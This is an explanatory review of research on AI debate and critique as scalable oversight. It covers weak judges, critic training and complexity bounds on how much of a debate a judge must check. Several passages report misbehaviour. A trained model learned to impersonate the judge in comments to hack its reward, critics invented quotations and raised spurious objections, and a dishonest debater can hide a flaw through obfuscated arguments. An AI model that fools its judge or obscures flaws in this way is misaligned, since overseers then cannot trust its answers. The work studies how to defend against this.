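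Even when a team mixes different models, discussion does not beat independent answers and a vote on questions with a right answer. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's discussion with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Discussion scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Across all their mixed teams, discussion was significantly behind the vote in five of the 20 combinations of team type and task, and ahead in one. Mixing models did help, but the benefit came through the vote. In 19 cases where a discussing team beat its best member by at least 10 points, the average improvement over that member was 13.5 points with discussion and 16.4 with independent voting.

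The martingale argument may explain this. In a mixed group, a weak agent gains from reading its peers because they are right more often than it is, while a strong agent loses because its peers are right less often. If every agent starts with equally firm beliefs and gives its peers equal weight, the gains and losses cancel. The safety experiment shows part of this pattern. Compared with revising alone, plain discussion cut Mistral's unsafe responses from 48.5% to 37.2% but raised those of Llama, the safest of the three, from 19.1% to 21.3%. The group's average still improved, so discussion did more than pull the agents toward their average. But a developer free to choose Llama alone would have gotten fewer unsafe responses.

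The type of question does not fully explain why results differ, since two studies disagree on the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, Wunderlich and colleagues found discussion 1.3 points ahead of voting, while Ferreira and colleagues found it 2.0 points behind on average. Model size may explain the disagreement, but the largest of the 23 models, with 109 billion parameters, still scored 70% with discussion and 71% with a vote. Differences this small may be mostly noise.

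Safety may be a real exception, partly because free-text responses are hard to put to a vote. That doesn't fully explain it, because Ferreira and colleagues also had models write short biographies, and independent drafts were more accurate than discussed ones (64.6% of checkable claims against 55.6%, although pooling nine drafts instead of three may have helped). Perhaps discussion helps more with safety because agents can recognise the flaw more easily. A model that reads a refusal next to its own instructions for making a weapon has a clear reason to change its answer, but seeing two confident calculations with different results gives it much less help in deciding which is right.

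## What does a critique buy a weaker judge, and what does it cost?

In judged debate, a critique is meant to help the judge, so it can be worth the time and compute even if the agent it criticises never changes its answer. With capable models, a single critique made weaker judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, using about half the tokens of a full debate. In training, a critic kept a model from learning to fool its judge, but half of each training batch went to the critic and the model learned more slowly.

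### Judges who can see the whole question

In the early experiments that favoured debate, the debaters usually had information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of it came from debaters quoting useful evidence. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy in tests where the judge saw everything.

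Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic helps a judge that already has the problem and the proposed answer. In their version of debate, a proposer writes an answer. A critic, a copy of the same model, reads the answer, decides whether to agree, and gives its reasons. The two then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model rules on whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Unlike the consultants in the 2024 experiments, it never has to argue for an answer it rejects.

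Two shorter formats leave out the speeches. In one, the judge reads only the answer, and in the other, the judge also reads the critic's first message.

The experiments measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, a score that penalises a judge for accepting everything. For the verdict "correct", let $P$ be the share of answers the judge called correct that really were, and $R$ the share of correct answers that the judge recognised. Then

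$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The same formula gives a score for the verdict "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. On one set of puzzles, the proposer was right 60.8% of the time. A judge who accepted every answer would also be right 60.8% of the time, but would score about 76 out of 100 on "correct" and zero on "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of 38.

The first experiments covered 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and reproduce a hidden grid exactly. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added olympiad-style mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in all eight combinations.

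| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
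| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and puzzles, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. When the judge in the larger Qwen pair was given a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell from 14 points to 7.

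Consultancy is a weak baseline in mathematics because the consultant's speeches made every judge do worse than it did with the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well with no help as with debate. Showing the judge only the answer also takes the least compute. Compared with that format, one critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four of the eight pairings and changed it by less than 3 points in the other four.

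A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 rewards balanced verdicts and that consultancy pushes a judge towards agreeing, so debate could score higher just because its judges disagree more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. If both judges had guessed at random but accepted answers as often as the real ones did, debate would have led by only about one point. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points in the three pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles. On mathematics, it rose by 1.5 to 5 points.

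Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. With the Gemini pair, the judge wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of cases after consultancy and in 8.3% after debate, while wrong rejections stayed below 1%. The other two pairings had similar drops. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, a wrong acceptance matters more than a wrong rejection, because the model learns to repeat the flaw, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

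### When a judge can use a critique

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only in the pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

Researchers often justify critique by arguing that checking an answer is easier than finding one, but the first condition is stricter than that. Checking was easier for every debater model in the code and puzzle experiments. Working alone, the debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. In the two pairings where debate failed, however, the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic, so the critic had nothing to add.

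A programming problem called "Construct a tree" illustrates the second condition. The program had to determine whether a tree with $n$ nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to $s$, and the proposed solution rejected only values of $s$ below $n$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the problem statement, found no mistake and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked out the bound itself and tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, for which the program output yes although the minimum is 5. Checking this claim and one small example was far easier than solving the original problem.

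In one failed case, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program went wrong when its input was zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. In its table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for zero that did not exist, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence. With a critique to summarise, this judge did less checking of its own. It did some in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

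Even the better judges may have checked the critiques less than these figures suggest. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own score. In a separate table, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap probably arises because questions that mislead a strong critic are harder for everyone. Still, Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the benefit probably comes from judges accepting a better classifier's verdicts without checking them.

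If that is so, a supervisor could get nearly the same verdicts by asking the critic directly and dropping the judge. But scalable oversight needs the judge because the supervisor may not trust the critic. These experiments didn't reward critics for misleading anyone, so they leave open how well a judge who tends to agree with the critic would do against a critic that had learned to mislead.

### The price of one critique

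The proposer finishes its answer before the critic starts, so a critique uses none of the proposer's thinking budget. This avoids the loss that Christiano described, but adds to total compute, elapsed time and the judge's reading. The table shows the tokens and money that Elasky and colleagues estimate for one verdict in the three successful pairings on code and puzzles. It excludes the initial answer, which every format needs.

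| Debater / judge | Answer only | One critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 21,100 ($0.016) | 30,600 ($0.021) | 38,000 ($0.035) | 60,300 ($0.059) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 25,900 ($0.06) | 43,400 ($0.13) | 59,100 ($0.22) | 89,900 ($0.49) |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 25,100 ($0.43) | 57,200 ($0.76) | 89,600 ($1.48) | 107,900 ($1.55) |

One critique uses about half the tokens of a full debate and costs between a quarter and a half as much. It is also cheaper than consultancy in all three pairings, so its lead over consultancy cannot come from extra compute.

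With the Gemini pair, adding the critic's first message cut the number of wrong verdicts on 120 puzzles from 29 to 11, at about 117,000 tokens, or 47 cents, per corrected verdict. Adding the speeches cut the number from 11 to 10, and that one correction took 5.6 million tokens and cost about $43. With the larger Qwen pair, the speeches made the judge slightly less accurate. Across the three successful pairings, the verdicts with and without the speeches agreed in 94% to 99% of cases.

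With the smallest judge, the speeches changed far more verdicts but still did not help. On code, they turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but accuracy barely changed. On mathematics, the score fell by 5 points.

A judge needs 2 to 9 minutes to rule on an answer alone and 5 to 25 minutes to rule on a full debate, including the speeches. Elasky and colleagues list the same times for one critique as for no critique, but only because they counted the judge's time and not the wait for the critic.

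Elasky and colleagues also tried a second consultant, to test whether debate wins simply because it involves a second agent. Each consultant wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the other's. On code, the score for the larger Qwen pair rose from 69.5 to 71.7, which could easily be chance and is still well below the 83 that debate reached. The score for the smaller pair fell from 69.4 to 63.8. Two consultants used roughly twice as many tokens as one, and more than a debate. Adding a second one-sided argument therefore doesn't replace having an agent check the first. But the test covered only code, and they call it preliminary.

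It also leaves out the simplest alternative, a judge who spends the same extra tokens thinking again about the answer. The nearest comparison is with a stronger judge. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model raised the score on the bare answer from 66.1 to 80.1, while the score with one critique stayed at about 85. The stronger judge alone therefore achieved most of the gain that the critique had given the weaker one. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, full debate's remaining lead over consultancy was no longer significant. Using a stronger judge helps when a trusted one is available, but scalable oversight is mostly about situations in which none is.

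### Selecting answers that please the judge

In these tests, the judge sees one ordinary answer per problem. Training is harder on the judge because it pushes the model toward whatever the judge rewards. If the judge overrates some rare kind of wrong answer, a single test will rarely include it, but a model in training can learn to produce it every time.

A simple way to imitate this pressure is best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the judge. Suppose there is a pool of $N$ answers, and rank them so that the judge's favourite has rank $N$. If the $n$ samples come from the pool with replacement, the answer with rank $r$ wins with probability

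$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose one answer in a pool of 50 is wrong but is the judge's favourite. A random draw picks it 2% of the time, best-of-10 selection 18%, best-of-20 33%, and best-of-100 87%. An extra round of debate that exposed this answer would seem wasteful in an ordinary test, where it would change only one verdict in 50, but it would change most outcomes under strong selection such as best-of-100.

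Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this method in 2026 to test whether more rounds make a judge harder to exploit. The group chose 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. For each one, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker open model then scored the results by the probability it gave to the word "yes". This tree of responses took about 52,500 calls and cost $500 per problem, nearly all of it for rebuttals, because each round multiplies the number of branches.

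On the programming problems, selecting solutions more strongly by the judge's score alone eventually made the winning solutions less likely to be correct, even as their scores rose. When the judge also read critiques, this effect disappeared and accuracy rose. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than the one-off tests by Elasky and colleagues suggest. In an earlier version of their post, they warned against treating their result as evidence about training, where later speeches might give a model more varied experience to learn from.

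The Arcadia team made the critic more persuasive by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques, but found no clear change in overall accuracy compared with ordinary critiques. Accuracy improved on five of ten programming problems, mainly because the stronger critics found an input on which the program failed. On one problem that was too hard for any critic, selection favored critiques that sounded convincing but found nothing.

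The researchers also checked whether the proposer could have made better use of the tokens. They let it think for as many tokens as the longest debate transcript contained, then selected among its answers without a critic. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal proofs. Writing a long proof seems to depend on one agent having enough room to finish it without interruption, and Christiano's loss should matter most in that situation.

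This control matches the length of only one debate, but the method scored each solution by averaging the judge's reactions to 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that this averaging produced a large part of the gain, while choosing harsher critiques added little except on the programming problems with rebuttals. A comparison at equal total compute would have to give the proposer or the judge as many tokens as all 50 critiques used. When the researchers let the judge reason at length and sampled it eight times on programming problems, it chose better among solutions shown without critiques, but critiques from the stronger model still helped more.

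The debaters ran without hidden reasoning to save money, so a critic had to search for flaws in the same message that the judge would read. It often announced two or three flaws that it then found to be harmless, and by the time it reached a real one, the judge had reason to doubt the critic. A critic needs hidden reasoning so that it can rule out harmless flaws before it writes to the judge.

One critique that the team presents as a success shows how little the judge may check. The problem is to find the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a star, starting from its centre. For a star with two arms of one step each, the proposed formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 for this case and left the judge fairly confident in the solution. The strong critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The true average is 5, because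 the walk takes one move to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The strong critique had therefore found a case where the formula fails, but miscalculated the correct answer.

### Training a model against a critic

*AI safety via debate* proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have only prompted existing models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception that trained its debaters. Previous attempts at such training had failed to make evaluators significantly more accurate. The 2024 debaters argued for assigned answers, so the study could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

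Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on rewards from an AI judge. It is prone to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the model soon became more accurate than that.

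In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on every attempt. For example, if six favoured the solution, the proposer, which wrote it, received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither reward depended on the correct answers, which the researchers used for measurement.

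| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the true answers. The gain of two points is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent and because Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers only once. They admit that assuming independence overstates the certainty.

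The results after the baseline's peak matter more, because a developer without true answers has no way to know when to stop training and could easily run past it. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving reviewer, and it did so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its approval rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step and accuracy held steady.

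This also complicates any comparison at equal compute. The baseline reaches 72.6% with less training than debate needs if it is stopped at exactly the right moment, but it gets worse with longer training. Extra compute helps the baseline only if something else, such as a critic, prevents the model from learning to fool the judge.

### What the critic costs during training

About half of every batch trained the critic, which left half to improve the solutions. Two players learning at once can also destabilise each other, so Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's. Both changes slow the proposer's learning, and debate took more steps to reach its peak.

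Adding a critic also raises the number of model calls per useful example. For each problem, the method picks one turn to train, generates everything before it once, then samples several versions of that turn and continues each to a verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that it samples eight versions. The baseline then needs 8 solutions and 64 verdicts, or 72 calls. With a critic, a problem that trains the proposer needs 8 solutions, 8 critiques and 64 verdicts, and one that trains the critic needs 1 solution, 8 critiques and 64 verdicts. Half the problems train each role, so eight training examples for the proposer's solutions take 153 calls, 2.1 times as many as in the baseline. If the proposer also writes a rebuttal, only a third of the problems train the solutions, and the total rises to 243 calls, 3.4 times the baseline. Most of these calls are verdicts, and the compute they use depends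 on how much the judge reads and writes.

Under "compute and capacity costs", Kenton and colleagues first list the extra training steps. They also say that learning to criticise may interfere with learning to solve problems, because the same weights are used for both. Two separate models would avoid this but double the memory needed. They add that debate makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning generally harder to get right.

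None of this recurs after training, because developers then discard the critic, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post with the same title as the paper. But in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critique adds time and compute to every verdict.

Training only the proposer, against a critic that never changes, would take less compute than training both. But when Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary trials, fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and the team concluded that the two players must learn together. A proposer that trains for a long time against a fixed critic can presumably learn to get past it, just as it learns to get past a fixed judge. The Arcadia results suggest that a fixed critic might be enough, since stronger critics barely improved on ordinary ones. However, the Kenton trials applied far more optimisation pressure than picking the best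 of ten samples, and the Arcadia team had itself suggested that a better critic might help only under stronger optimisation.

Using the judge's effort differently did not work as well as adding a critic either. In one test, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, with the total number of judgements unchanged. The model fooled the judge faster than before, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to its correctness. In another test, the model had to present its solution in short numbered steps to make checking easier. Accuracy peaked lower, possibly because following the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics.

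### An extra round for a weaker judge

An extra round of debate can partly make up for a judge that reasons less. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the model learned to fool this judge very quickly. One critique slowed this, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the model trained with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as one trained with the normal judge and only a critique.

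The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with the finding that rebuttals rarely change a capable judge's verdicts. This suggests that rebuttals might be worth adding when a developer must keep the judge's part short and can use more of the debaters' compute instead.

In the rebuttals, the proposer used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct, while critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic because only the proposer's first answer is kept after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, regardless of the truth.

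### The 150-word limit

In early runs with no limit on message length, the critic wrote longer and longer messages until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, because the proposer lost whether or not it was right and so had little incentive to be right.

Telling the critic to be honest did not prevent this behaviour. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and by late training it rarely confirmed them. Critics prompted to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

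Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's visible message to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The critic could still think privately at any length, so the limit reduced the judge's reading without restricting the critic's thinking. In the Arcadia tests, critics could write up to three paragraphs but had no space to think before writing.

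Some flaws can be explained in a short message. The objection in the tree problem needs only a formula and one small example, which would fit within 50 words. A flaw that depends on several distant steps of a long argument may not fit within 150 words, and the critic would have to assert it without showing why. A judge who cannot follow the assertion must either take the critic's word or ignore a real error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that finding a less restrictive way to balance the game is an important open problem.

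We cannot tell from their runs how much harm a word limit does. Accuracy peaked at about the same level under all three limits, so tripling the length had no visible benefit. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The problems had short final answers, and the judge only had to decide whether the answer was correct. For a research plan or a large program, where the reasons matter as much as the conclusion, 150 words might leave out much more.

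A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a less reassuring result. Its developers trained a smaller model on easier mathematics and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think they set this limit because the model could otherwise solve most of the problems from the start. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants only the trained proposer, but it would be a serious fault for anyone who planned to use the same critic and judge to check work after training.

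Even an honest critic that can reliably tell whether an answer is right may struggle to convince the judge. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the true answers to reward it. It learned reasonably well when its task was to classify solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when its task was to lead the judge to the correct verdict. Since the critic could learn to recognise errors, giving it more time to think would not remove the obstacle. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to give up its first impression.

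## How little of a debate must the judge check?

In theory, a judge can settle a debate about a million-step computation by checking a single step. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. The theorems behind this result leave nearly all the work to the debaters, but differ in how much work that is and in what the debaters must be able to do.

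### A fast judge and perfect debaters

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the length $n$ of the question (as $n^2$, say, rather than $2^n$). They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. On its own, the judge could decide only problems that can be solved in polynomial time. If one AI system proposed solutions, the judge could also decide problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Each further turn of debate lets the judge decide more problems, and a polynomial number of turns is enough for all of PSPACE.

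In a debate about how many prime numbers lie below $2^{200}$, the judge has to check only one number. The first debater, Alice, gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the second debater, Bob, says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

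The judge has done some addition and subtraction and one quick test. But Alice needs exact counts, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40,000 years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. Bob needs the same counts to know which half to dispute.

The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on the debaters' work. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments analogies and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded only that a weak judge need not, in principle, hold back a strong AI system.

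### Counting the bits a judge reads

A polynomial-time judge can still need far more time than a person has. For a question a million bits long, $n^2$ steps is a trillion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem, $DQC(f)$, as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict against any dishonest debater. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The length of the transcript does not count toward this number.

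Their main tool is cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020. Suppose a circuit computes the answer. A circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0 on the question, and Bob claims that it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
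2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up the value that Alice gave for it and for its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

Bob wins if the gate he points to is wrong, or if it is the final gate and Alice has written 1 there, because that contradicts her claim. Otherwise Alice wins. If her claim is true, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has nothing to point to. If it is false, correct values would produce a 1 at the final gate, so she must either write that 1 or falsify a gate.

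Naming one gate among $s$ takes $\log_2 s$ bits. The judge reads those, one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, so

$$DQC(f)\le\log_2(\text{size})+3$$

For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, the judge makes at most 20 + 1 + 2 = 23 queries, while Alice writes 1,048,576 values.

| Gates in the circuit | Values Alice writes | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | 1,024 | 13 |
| $2^{20}$ | 1,048,576 | 23 |
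| $2^{30}$ | 1.07 billion | 33 |
| $2^{40}$ | 1.1 trillion | 43 |

Doubling Alice's work adds one query for the judge. Bob's work grows with hers, because he may have to check every gate to find the faulty one.

Some problems in PSPACE need computations too long for anyone to write out. For these, the debaters first hold a debate of the kind that Irving and colleagues described, with a polynomial number of turns. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation that the fast judge would perform on the transcript, and Bob names one gate. The real judge checks only that gate and never has to run the fast judge's algorithm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this two-stage debate to prove that

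$$\text{PSPACE/poly}=\{f: DQC(f)\le O(\log n)\}$$

The suffix "/poly" means that the judge also receives advice of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content. The problems in this class are exactly those that debate can decide with a number of queries proportional to $\log n$.

A judge cannot do much better than $\log n$. Since each query returns one bit, a judge who makes $\ell$ of them can reach at most $2^\ell$ different places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the $n$ bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires

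$$\ell\ge\log_2 n$$

A judge who picks places at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least $\log_2 n-3$ queries.

For a question of $n$ = 1 million bits, the judge needs at least 20 queries. The upper limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove depends on the size of the circuit that would judge the ordinary debate. It is 43 queries for a circuit of $n^2$ gates and 63 for one of $n^3$ gates, although they conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem is. It may be hard to find a natural problem that needs even slightly more than the minimum. Proving that some problem with quickly checkable solutions needs $\log_2 n+6$ queries would also prove that it needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates, and the best such bound they cite is about $5n$.

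A count of 23 one-bit queries is a poor guide to how many minutes a person would need. Anyone can check an AND gate at a glance and everyone agrees on what it does, but a disputed step in a real debate might be a sentence in a contract that relies on definitions forty pages earlier, and two careful readers may disagree about it. Experiments would have to measure how long people take to make such judgements. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and know exactly how the judge decides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would still be enough if the debaters had limited computation, the judge were a language model that nobody can inspect, or the verdict depended on human values. They also leave open whether debates between real language models would show the same logarithmic growth.

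### What honest debaters have to spend

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), an earlier paper, had already limited the debaters' computation. It treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. It counts the honest debater's time, the judge's time and the number of questions the judge puts to people. The honest debater must be able to win within its time limit even if the dishonest one has unlimited time.

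Let $T$ be the number of steps in the full computation, including every point at which it consults human judgement. Let $S$ be the memory it uses and $l$ the length of one question to a person. The bounds are:

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers are fixed | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| The same, with cross-examination | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
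| People's answers vary, with cross-examination | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

The first protocol works like the prime-counting debate. Alice describes the state of the computation at its halfway point, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step remains. The judge has to read a full snapshot of the memory in each round, so the judge's time grows with $S$. The second protocol adds cross-examination, which lets the debaters and the judge question copies of either debater that have not seen the rest of the debate. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge asks people at most one question.

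The entry $O(1)$ means the number of questions stays the same however long the computation is. In an example from the paper, a language model drafts a legal contract in which a single misplaced comma could cost millions. Having human raters read every draft in full would make training too expensive. In this debate, they would read a fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

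Limiting the number of questions put to people matters most in training. Alice and Bob need human judgement at almost every step, but they predict it from what they have already learned about people, so only the judge's questions go to human raters. A developer can therefore train on longer and longer computations by buying more processors, without hiring more raters. After training, the debate still runs on each new problem but without any people, and a user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Every answer therefore still takes a lot of compute, unlike in the 2018 proposal, where a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

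The honest debater's overhead looks modest. For a computation of a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20, and this factor comes from keeping track of positions in the computation, not from long arguments. Almost the same bounds hold when Alice has to propose a solution before defending it, but they then exclude the time she spends finding it.

### When people disagree

The third row of the table covers raters who give different answers to the same question. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and wants to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one study out and estimates that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

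The number of raters depends on $K$, which measures how much small changes in human answers can affect the final verdict. If the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final verdict changes by less than $K$ points. When every step of a computation matters, $K$ can be as large as $T$, and the protocol saves human judgement only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$.

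Even a very stable computation can be expensive. In the published protocol, the judge settles one disputed probability with

$$r=192\,d^2\ln 100,\qquad d=\lceil150K\rceil$$

samples of human judgement. For $K=1$, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. The number would be the same for a thousand steps or a trillion, so it counts as constant, but no developer could pay for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that made the proof work, and their computer-checked version uses different ones. In practice, a hundred raters would measure a share of 75% to within about nine points, which might be accurate enough for the caffeine review. But the theorem would no longer guarantee the result.

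### A transcript too long to write

The honest debater's time depends on $T$, the number of steps in a version of the argument that people could check. $T$ may be far larger than the number of steps the AI system took to reach its answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an extreme case, in which a model has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data, but justifying the shortcut to a person would take about as many steps as there are in the data. A protocol that requires the full justification is then useless, even though the judge would check only one line.

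This loss differs from the one Christiano pointed out in 2016, but both use the same budget. Alice may spend little time reading Bob's objections and still have to use most of her tokens turning a quick answer into one that people can check.

Recursion can shorten the transcript. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If she instead writes her original 1,000 steps, lets Bob choose one, and expands only that one, she writes 2,000. Further levels of recursion save more. But this works only if Bob can tell which of Alice's steps is wrong.

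### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes showed in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this requirement, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and neither debater knows an efficient way to do that.

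If Bob guesses a range, Alice divides it again and he has to guess again. Alice can lie with almost no computation, but refuting her takes more computation than Bob has. Similar arguments arose in Barnes's experiments with human debaters, so the problem is not limited to specially constructed puzzles.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and so on until a person judges the last subclaim. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error.

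Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

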